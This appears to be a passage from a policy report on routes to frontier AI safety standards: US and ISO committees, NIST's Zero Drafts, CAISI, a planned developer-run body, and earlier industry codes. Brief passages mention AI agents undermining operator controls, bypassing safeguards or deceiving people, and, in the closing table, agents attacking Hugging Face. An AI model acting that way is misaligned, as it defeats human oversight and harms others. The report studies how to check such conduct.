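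The second condition is usually the harder one to meet. It lets a fairly small group of countries block a text, which gives the editors a reason to bargain. Each country that votes against has to explain its technical objections, and often the easiest way to win it over is to turn the requirement it objects to into a recommendation. The draft then passes with more support but fewer requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, consists entirely of guidance.

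A committee that cannot get enough votes can revise the draft and try again. It can also settle for a Technical Specification or a Technical Report, or let the project lapse.

### The preliminary work item on AI safety

SC 42's document on the safety of AI models, systems and applications is at the first of these stages. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the page for a podcast recorded in May, describes it as a new preliminary work item under James Gealy, who leads standardisation work at SaferAI. Gealy, an author of the Oxford memo, has also been editing ISO/IEC 42119-8, a separate SC 42 document on testing language models.

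The title suggests a wider scope than that of the INCITS project. Covering models as well as systems and applications matters because a frontier developer often releases a model before anyone knows which products will use it. But a document that also applies to ordinary business software would have to suit many organisations that never build a dangerous model, and their representatives might resist requirements written for a handful of companies. The subcommittee could address this by publishing the document in separate parts.

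SaferAI's researchers want thresholds tied to the likelihood of harm, but members of a standards body may be slow to accept requirements for numbers that rest on expert opinion.

Even without disagreements, an International Standard would take years. ISO lets committees choose a target of 18, 24 or 36 months from approving a proposal to publishing the standard. If SC 42 approved a full proposal at the start of 2027 and chose the 24- or 36-month target, it would publish the standard in early 2029 or early 2030.

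### How a US standard can become an international one

If INCITS finishes first, its text could give SC 42 a head start. American developers can plan for this from the beginning. ANSI asks on its project notice whether the standard is meant for submission to ISO or to JTC 1 (the joint ISO and IEC committee that includes SC 42), as the form used by ASA Standards shows.

ANSI could attach the text to a formal proposal as a first draft, which SC 42 would then take through the usual stages. Experts from other countries could rewrite it, which would take time but give them a stake in the result. Alternatively, ANSI could use the fast-track procedure, which allows a participating member of JTC 1 to submit an existing standard directly to the enquiry vote, skipping the proposal, preparatory and committee stages.

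The fast track suits a mature standard that other countries already use. A frontier AI standard written mainly by Americans would be a riskier candidate, since most voters would have had no part in writing it. On the figures above, nine countries with technical objections could stop it. Attaching the text to a proposal therefore seems the better choice, unless INCITS first brings in experts from several other countries.

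An international standard can also become a national one. In June 2026, ANSI listed a plan by the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute to adopt ISO's standards on snow throwers word for word as an American standard. INCITS could do the same with a finished SC 42 document, so the two projects need not produce competing standards. They will do so if the committees define thresholds or safeguards differently early on and companies start building their procedures around one set of definitions.

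### NIST's Zero Drafts

Committees spend much of their time producing a first draft for members to debate. In March 2025, NIST began its Zero Drafts pilot, an attempt to write that draft outside the committee. CADE's *NIST launches AI standards ‘Zero Drafts’ pilot project* explains that NIST is trying this because the formal process, though necessary for rigour, can be slow. The early topics included documentation and testing. ANSI (2025) also mentions maps of AI concepts and terminology, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content.

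NIST's stated procedure for its Zero Drafts begins with proposing topics and asking which ones matter most. NIST then publishes a concept paper on the direction a standard might take, collects comments, and writes an initial draft. It revises the draft through further rounds and submits the text to a standards body as a proposal. NIST (2025) sets out NIST's own procedures for writing American National Standards on the exchange of information between computer systems, but for the Zero Drafts NIST has chosen to stop at the proposal. In an announcement about the testing draft, NIST specifies that the proposal will go to a private-sector body.

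In July 2026 NIST released "Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation", which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) calls the first document in the pilot. It offers templates for describing datasets and models consistently, and advice on common problems. The comment period ran until September 16. NIST plans more rounds of comment before it submits the final draft, and does not seem to have submitted any text yet.

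It is unclear how many zero drafts NIST has released. In late July, Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, told an audience in Denver that NIST had released two initial zero drafts, one on documentation and one on testing. Schlenoff heads NIST's division for AI research, measurement and standards and should know the number, but he may have been counting the outline of the testing document that NIST circulated in 2025.

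The documentation draft is relevant to the frontier frameworks in a modest but useful way. Disclosure is one practice a committee could already write requirements for, and common templates would make it easier to see what a company had left out. But a template has little effect on a company that publishes nothing. The draft also does not address which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough.

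The draft standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is closer to those questions. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, offered NIST input based on its members' expertise and the consensus in its technical reports. Business groups have also welcomed the process. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised it as inclusive and grounded in science.

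It is less clear that the pilot saves time. NIST took about sixteen months to get from the launch to its first initial draft, and a standards body that accepts the text must still put it through its own procedure. The body can also decline the proposal or rewrite it. Committee members who have already commented on several public drafts may settle the remaining disputes sooner, but no one can tell until a Zero Draft has become a standard.

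### The part of CAISI and other safety institutes

The US government's experts on frontier models work in another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for capabilities that matter to national security. CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after an executive order required agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

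NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads the agency's work on standards, even though CAISI has "standards" in its name. In slides from March, NIST (2026) gives the laboratory a major role in carrying out the government's AI plan. Schlenoff puts standards, including the Zero Drafts, under the laboratory and gives CAISI the assessment of American and foreign models. CAISI also has unusual access to companies. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The people with the most direct experience of testing frontier models are therefore not in charge of the Zero Drafts, and much of what they learn may be too sensitive to put in a public draft.

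CAISI and its predecessor have written guidance on frontier AI, but NIST has issued it as government guidance and does not appear to have submitted any of it to a standards body as a Zero Draft. The earliest example is the 2024 draft "Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models", which Mondaq's *NIST Issues New AI Risk Mitigation Guidelines And Software* summarises. It set seven objectives for developers:

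- anticipate how people could misuse a model;
- plan how to manage that risk;
- protect the model against theft;
- measure the risk of misuse;
- manage the risk before release;
- respond to misuse after release;
- be open about misuse and how the company deals with it.

These objectives cover most parts of a frontier safety framework. If NIST had offered the draft to INCITS or SC 42, a committee could have started from a text that no developer had written.

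In October 2026, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they cover agents that act without instruction and undermine their operator's controls. Developers have committed to least in this part of their frameworks. The INCITS committee could draw on the practices, although they deal mainly with handling incidents and do not include criteria for when a model is too risky to train. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* suggests that NIST intends to continue this approach by updating its own publications on incident response.

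CAISI plans to contribute to standards on AI agents. According to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, it will hold technical meetings and look for gaps that voluntary guidelines could fill, under an initiative that began in February 2026. That month, its acting director, Austin Mayron, presented this work as a way to help industry adopt agents, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). Better security for agents would also help with safety, but the initiative does not promise a standard on catastrophic risk.

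A government agency that issues guidance directly can publish within months and revise the text when the evidence changes, without waiting for a ballot. If it hands the guidance to a standards body instead, other interested parties get a say and the result is something auditors can use, but the agency loses control of the wording. The agency could do both by publishing guidance first and submitting a later version to the standards body once developers have tried it.

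Safety institutes outside the United States do not appear to have submitted frontier guidance in this way either. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for a larger role because the institutes combine technical staff with government standing and the ability to bring people together. It compares three groupings: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, a group that includes both the United States and China, and a globally inclusive one. The Seoul group would probably find it easiest to agree on a draft. But an institute has no vote of its own in SC 42, and countries left out of a narrow group could still oppose its draft there.

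### How the routes compare

The assessments below are inferences from the rules and the progress so far.

| | INCITS | SC 42 | Zero Draft, then a standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No fixed date; probably the quickest route to a formal standard | 18 to 36 months after a proposal passes, plus the preliminary stage | About 16 months to a first draft, then the receiving body's full procedure |
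| Openness | Interested parties can join; public comment on the draft | Participation through national bodies; little public view before the enquiry stage | Anyone can comment on successive drafts, but NIST writes the text |
| Expertise | Good access to the leading US developers | Strong on risk management; knowledge of frontier models depends on the delegations | Strong on measurement; frontier testers are mostly in CAISI |
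| Reach | United States first | International, and national bodies can adopt the text | Depends on the receiving body |
| Signs of failure | No draft for comment, or a draft that restates current company practice | The preliminary item lapses, the enquiry vote fails, or a report replaces the standard | No body accepts the draft, or the committee strips out its substance |

Weakened requirements are harder to notice from outside than a stalled project, which visibly misses its deadlines. ISO committees do not normally publish their working drafts, so a requirement ("shall") can become a recommendation ("should") before the public sees any text. INCITS will have to release a draft for comment, but much of the negotiation may be over by then. Because NIST's Zero Drafts are public, anyone can compare the text NIST submits with the final standard and count the requirements that were dropped.

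INCITS looks like the most promising place to start for frontier AI. It has a project on the right subject, and the companies that would have to follow the standard are close at hand. The main danger of that closeness is that a committee starting from the companies' published processes may produce a standard they already meet. A text from CAISI would give the other members an alternative to compare with those processes. If INCITS moves too slowly, developers could turn to the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up for themselves.

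## Drafting in a body run by the developers

Developers could also write common rules in a body of their own, without waiting for a committee of outsiders to agree. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea goes back to a proposal Demis Hassabis made in July 2026, when he was running Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but the current plan doesn't include federal oversight.

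### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for a US standards body that would test the most capable models before release. Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would have to attract leading researchers and pay for large-scale testing. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

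The body would first choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of capability, and set thresholds on them. Any model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer released the weights. Developers would share such models with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Less capable models, for instance from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

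Reviewers would test for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and check whether AI agents try to bypass their safeguards or deceive people. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests. Initially, the body would consult the developers on test design. Later, it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the developers, who could otherwise tune their models to do well on them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about once a quarter at first.

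Taking part would be voluntary until the body had shown that its tests worked. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

Hassabis's proposal lists what the tests should cover but not which results should stop a release, the same question on which developers' own frameworks are weakest. The compulsory stage would also need the government to act. Even so, Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

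### How the financial model works

Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees US brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules for these firms, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. Its members' fees pay for this work, and it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets.

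FINRA's power comes largely from the law. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join, so expulsion can put it out of business. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, so it could reject a rule that the largest brokers wrote to keep out smaller competitors. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas a frontier AI body would depend on a handful of companies for its budget and technical knowledge. As long as membership was voluntary, any of them could threaten to leave over a rule it disliked. Government oversight would therefore probably matter more for AI than it does for brokers.

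Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a stronger role for government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's preference for a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day.

### From the proposal to SAFA

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing such a body before September 12, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies now planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch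 by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. These details came from unnamed people familiar with the plan, so they are less certain than the talks themselves, which OpenAI confirmed.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the draft stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

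The reports give SAFA four main tasks:

- support tests of models by third parties before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- decide what qualifies an organisation or a person to audit a developer.

The work on voluntary commitments comes closest to codifying the frameworks. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, a Turkish account, describes a common standard of practice on top of the three companies' existing frameworks. SAFA would define which incidents count as serious and what information a company should share about them. Auditors would need suitable expertise, technical capacity and security of their own. A drafter could turn much of this into requirements fairly soon, since an auditor can check whether a company filed a report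 or hired a qualified tester. But the four tasks don't include agreeing on capability thresholds, so SAFA could complete them all and still leave each company to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes similar industry worries about CAISI's expertise and funding. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. Some members want SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's. CAISI could keep the tests that need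 classified information and SAFA could take on the rest, though nobody appears to have agreed on such a split.

Membership is also undecided, and the planners do not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and 李 reports that its standards could apply to those developers later if their models became capable enough. That would probably require their agreement or a law.

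The group has discussed candidates to lead the body, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list. An independent leader would help SAFA's credibility, but it would matter more whether that person could publish a finding against a founding company without that company's consent.

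The plan has kept FINRA's private form but so far lacks the features that give FINRA its authority.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC approves most rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary at first, later compulsory for frontier models in the US market | Undecided |
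| Checking | FINRA inspects its members | The body tests models, with help from federal agencies | Support for third-party tests; its own testing undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once the tests are compulsory | Not set out |

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had, but no company or major news organisation seems to have confirmed this. Under a separate White House accord, the three companies and three others have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will therefore probably choose their auditors before SAFA has decided what qualifications an auditor needs.

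### Whether its rules would be a consensus standard

As planned, SAFA's rules would probably not count as a consensus standard, because only three developers would have agreed on them and no recognised body would have approved them. By contrast, ANSI has invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join the INCITS project.

SAFA could apply to ANSI for accreditation as a standards developer. It would then have to follow ANSI's public procedure and keep any one interest from dominating. That would take away some of the speed that makes a private body attractive. SAFA could instead write drafts and hand them to INCITS, as NIST plans to do with its Zero Drafts.

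The Frontier Model Forum already does part of this preparatory work. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum brings its members' specialists together, publishes technical reports on the members' practices and comments on government drafts. It does not impose requirements on its members or certify that they meet any. SAFA would go further by turning shared practices into rules and deciding who is qualified to check compliance.

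The founders could have given these tasks to the Forum. They may have created a new body partly because Meta belongs to the Forum and Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Three companies that already want common rules can agree on a text faster than a larger group that includes an opponent, but the company most likely to object would have no part in drafting it.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June 2026 with a different role. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for assessors. If a standard required a developer to test its safeguards, for example, a specification might list the records an assessor should ask to see. Different companies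 often supply the model, the computing infrastructure and the final application, and OpenAI expects common criteria to let assessors reuse evidence from one part when they check another.

Appia could make a consensus standard easier to audit, but it would still need someone else to decide what developers must do. If it started from a vague requirement, either its specification would also be vague or Appia would have to make that decision itself. Anyone will be able to read the specifications, but whether they represent a consensus depends on who takes part in approving them.

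### The case for speed and expertise

A developer-run body could in principle work much faster than ISO. SC 42 is unlikely to publish a standard on AI safety before 2029, while Hassabis wants to revise tests every quarter. David Robinson, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI until he resigned, says in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks".

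The developers also employ many of the people who know how these models fail. Their staff can compare test results and near misses that no outside committee has seen, and the companies can pay for computing that a government centre may struggle to afford. A private body would be less exposed to changes of political direction. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that companies already have internal safety systems and now need independent standard-setting and auditing, which he prefers to a regulator under White House control. His argument supports a private body only if that body is also independent of the companies, and SAFA has not yet shown that it would be.

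The case for speed is strongest for test methods and incident forms, which need frequent revision and whose errors a body can easily correct. It is much weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable, which even the Frontier Model Forum does not want to leave to developers. SAFA's speed is also unproven, since it does not appear to have published any draft.

### Who gets to write the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on September 13, he wrote that nobody disputes the need for guardrails. He sees the disagreement as being over who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

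Cohere competes with these companies and had the lowest score in SaferAI's comparison of frameworks, so it has its own reasons to resist rules they write. But it does not seem to oppose common standards. In November it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments in a declaration that commits its signatories to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign. Cohere's signature fits Gomez's claim that he objects to who controls the drafting.

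Hassabis's proposal partly answers him by giving open-source developers a seat on the board and exempting models below the frontier. That seat would not help much if the founders could always outvote its holder, and SAFA has not settled even its membership yet. Agreements among competitors can also breach antitrust law. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes a lawsuit that already accuses several developers of agreeing to slow their products' improvement.

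David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes the related argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies with many small custom models cannot. He was attacking Amodei's plans for legislation, which he called "regulatory capture", but the point also applies to private rules. Exempting models below a size threshold would deal with this. However, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, points out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. Lowering the threshold would cover more of that risk but burden more small developers. There is good reason to let outsiders set the threshold, because the founding companies could benefit from a low one that holds back their rivals or a high one that exempts some of their own models.

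Others doubt that private rules are enough, however fairly the body is run. Robinson says that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law". A voluntary body cannot compel a company that doesn't join, and Zuckerberg, for example, wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Supporters can reply that voluntary rules are a first step, as they were in Hassabis's plan. But Amodei, whose company is one of SAFA's planners, wrote on November 30 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

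ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from August 2026, proposes that a regulator set the standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own analysis and independent research. The regulator could not let the standards fall below a level it had already set. This would guard against companies weakening the rules over time, but Congress would have to pass a law, which it had not done by early December.

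In 李's account, a person who has worked with the Frontier Model Forum takes a more cynical view of SAFA, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry. SAFA could counter that suspicion by publishing its drafts and reporting which companies fall short. It could also send its test methods and incident rules to INCITS, where Cohere, Meta and people from outside the industry would have a formal right to object.

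## What happened when earlier industry codes became standards

Companies in gene synthesis, chemicals and offshore oil wrote their own safety codes before a standards body, outside auditors or a regulator took them up. The change took 14 to 17 years in each industry. In a fourth case, AI security, a government wrote the first text, and a European standards body published its own version about three months later.

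### Gene synthesis

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from a customer's sequence. In 2002, researchers built a working poliovirus from commercially available pieces of DNA, without starting from a live virus. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies acted partly to protect themselves from a scandal that could have hurt the whole industry, and from badly drafted laws. A 2004 US law against synthesising the smallpox virus had already defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the vaccine.

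Rival groups of companies then proposed different codes. An association of German firms drafted one in which human experts would examine the closest match to each order. Expert time was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In the summer of 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper check, in which software would compare orders with a prepared list and no expert would look at the result. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the two companies withdrew the proposal by September. The German association finished its code on November 3. On November 19, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and announced a protocol that kept the review by a human expert.

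IGSC's launch announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, listed the protocol's five parts. Members would screen the complete sequence of every gene order, screen customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and comply with regulations. If an order matched a pathogen or toxin, an expert would accept it, reject it, or ask for more information about the customer. Before joining, a company had to demonstrate that it could screen orders. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a separate research organisation, reports that IGSC did not require another test afterwards.

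Eight days after the IGSC's launch, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) released draft guidance. It issued the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary, and some people in the industry thought it set a lower standard than the one companies had already adopted. But it went further than the protocol on customers, describing warning signs that should lead a company to investigate.

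HHS also had to decide which sequences counted as dangerous, and it relied on existing legal lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. Some commenters wanted a broader definition, but HHS replied that nobody could yet write objective criteria for one. A company would compare each order with a public database and investigate if the closest match came from an organism on the lists. Companies could apply this rule consistently, but it was only a rough guide to danger. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) points out that many sequences unique to listed organisms are harmless, while some hazardous ones come from organisms not on the lists. AI design tools make the problem worse because they can produce a sequence that works like a dangerous one but differs enough to avoid a match.

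Biosecurity in gene synthesis reached an international standard in March 2024, more than 14 years after the IGSC announced its protocol, when ISO published ISO 20688-2, "Requirements for the production and quality control of synthesized gene fragments, genes, and genomes" (ISO, 2024). The standard is mostly about product quality, including purity, yield and size. Its clause on biosafety and biosecurity takes up about one of its nearly thirty pages.

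The standard still added something, since any producer can claim conformity to it, even one that has never joined the consortium. It also refers to screening stretches of 50 base pairs (the units of DNA length), whereas the 2010 guidance aimed to catch stretches of 200. But it gives an overview of the expected screening with "few details", according to *Taking stock of the biosecurity landscape* (2025), a presentation from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). A company would probably still need the consortium's protocol, or something like it, to know what to do when an order matched.

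ISO may now fill the gap. In June 2026 it registered a proposal for a third part of the standard, on screening, to give producers a way to implement the short clause in ISO 20688-2. The proposal (ISO, 2026) covers orders that a customer splits between companies, benchtop machines that print DNA, and the identification of dangerous sequences by what they do. Its title includes the words "screening requirements", but most of its scope describes guidance and recommended approaches. It is a preliminary work item, like SC 42's document on AI safety, so drafters still have time to decide whether it will set requirements or offer guidance.

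The United States has taken even longer to settle its policy. A federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government make research funding conditional on using compliant suppliers. The White House adopted that condition in 2024 but let suppliers attest to their own compliance. An executive order in 2025 required a revised framework, which the White House had not yet issued when *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* went to press in May 2026.

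Adoption of the voluntary rules has been fairly high. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance with the federal guidance was pervasive, even though no funding depended on it. According to Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the consortium has 36 companies with about 80 per cent of the market. There is much less evidence that the screening works. In January 2025, EBRC reported that providers still had no means of measuring how well their systems performed. A working group of the consortium had begun building a set of test sequences. The group's paper, *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, explains that accuracy is hard to assess because definitions of risk are ambiguous.

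Customers can also go to a company that does not screen. Berman cites a 2024 demonstration by MIT researchers of how easily someone could order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. She considers both the protocol and the ISO standard inadequate because adoption is uneven and nobody enforces them.

### Chemicals and Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following year, the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental commitments. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow codes on subjects such as process safety, pollution prevention and transport. They reported on their own progress, and the association did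 not require an outside check.

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record that Congress created after Bhopal and to which plants must by law report their emissions. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Between 1987 and 1996, members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly.

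King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little. But companies chose whether to join, so King and Lenox's comparison cannot fully separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in two studies published in 2013. Their pollution study found that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants. Their accident study found that the likelihood of an accident at members' plants fell by more than two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an accident is expensive for the plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

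The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided in 2002 to require independent auditors to certify that members were following Responsible Care, which had reached the United States 14 years earlier. Members could choose between the council's own management system and RC14001, which combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001, the international standard on environmental management.

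The council based RC14001 on ISO 14001, which auditors already knew how to use, and added only what was specific to its industry. Ziosi and colleagues recommend a similar approach for frontier AI. One drawback is that ISO 14001 sets no limits on emissions. A company sets its own objectives and the auditor checks that it has a system for pursuing them, so a certified plant can still pollute more than its neighbour. The studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mostly cover the years before certification, so they show how the programme performed without compulsory audits but provide little evidence about RC14001.

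### Offshore oil and Recommended Practice 75

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, wrote its offshore safety code in response to a regulator's proposal. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Three years later, the US Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, proposed that operators have a formal system for managing safety. The API offered to write a code for such systems and published it as Recommended Practice 75 in 1993. The regulator agreed to see how far companies would adopt it voluntarily.

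Recommended Practice 75 covered analysing hazards, controlling changes to equipment, training staff, investigating accidents and several other subjects. It remained voluntary for 17 years. In 2009 the regulator proposed making just four elements compulsory: hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures and equipment maintenance. The rule was unfinished when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. That October, the regulator's successor issued a rule that made the whole document compulsory.

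This was quick because officials could cite an existing document that operators already knew. Companies had about a year to comply. But text written as advice is hard to turn into law. A separate drilling rule from the same month required operators to read "should" as "must" in the industry documents it cited. The industry objected that this would turn thousands of recommendations into legal duties, and the regulator seems to have dropped the requirement in 2012.

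The 2010 rule also let a company use its own qualified staff for audits. In 2013, the regulator required independent auditors from accredited organisations and gave every worker the authority to stop a job that looked dangerous. Both measures went beyond the trade association's text and the 2010 rule.

In 2011, the presidential commission on the spill argued that the API's role as the industry's main lobbyist compromised its ability to set safety standards, and that its standards tended to reflect what the least willing members would accept. The effect of making Recommended Practice 75 compulsory is hard to isolate because the rule applied to every operator at once, leaving no comparison group, and new drilling rules took effect at the same time. A National Research Council committee warned in 2012 that an inspector with a checklist could confirm that a company had a safety system without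 learning whether it worked.

### AI security and the ETSI standard

In January 2025 the UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which contains 13 principles for protecting AI systems from attacks such as tampering with training data or stealing a model. The government had consulted on a draft the previous year and drawn on earlier guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It intended the code to become a standard, so it used "shall" and "should" as ISO does and announced that it would submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

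ETSI published its version, which kept the 13 principles, in April 2025 as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, "Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems". A full European Standard, EN 304 223, followed about nine months later, after national standards bodies had voted on it. The process took ETSI a year, compared with more than a decade in the other industries, although much of the argument had already taken place during the government's consultation.

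No one appears to have measured yet whether companies that follow the standard suffer fewer successful attacks. An earlier British code suggests what might happen to the standard's text. In 2018 the British government published 13 guidelines on the security of household devices that connect to the internet. ETSI turned them into a specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. When Britain made security compulsory for these products in 2024, the legal requirements covered only three subjects, all among the easiest to check: passwords, the reporting of security flaws, and how long a product would receive updates.

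The AI standard overlaps with the part of a frontier framework that covers protecting model weights, and its drafters could rely on decades of work in computer security. It does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the time it took to develop is a poor basis for estimating how long a committee would need to agree on them.

### How frontier AI compares

| | Existing measurement | Outside audit | Triggering accident | Regulator in the background |
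|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis | Matching against legal lists; no established test of screening performance | A test on joining the consortium; later, self-attestation | None, though a journalist's order caused alarm | Voluntary guidance; a funding condition now under revision |
| Responsible Care | Good for emissions and accidents | None required at first; compulsory after the 2002 decision | Bhopal | Strong environmental and workplace regulators |
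| Recommended Practice 75 | Good for injuries and spills, weaker for the quality of a safety system | None required at first; independent audits after the 2013 rule | Piper Alpha, then Deepwater Horizon | A regulator that had already proposed a rule |
| AI security | Fair, using established security tests | Not compulsory | None | The government wrote the text |
| Frontier AI | Fair for capabilities, poor for risk | Limited reviews; six companies have promised external auditors | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, without a catastrophe | Some laws on transparency; no federal body that can block a release |

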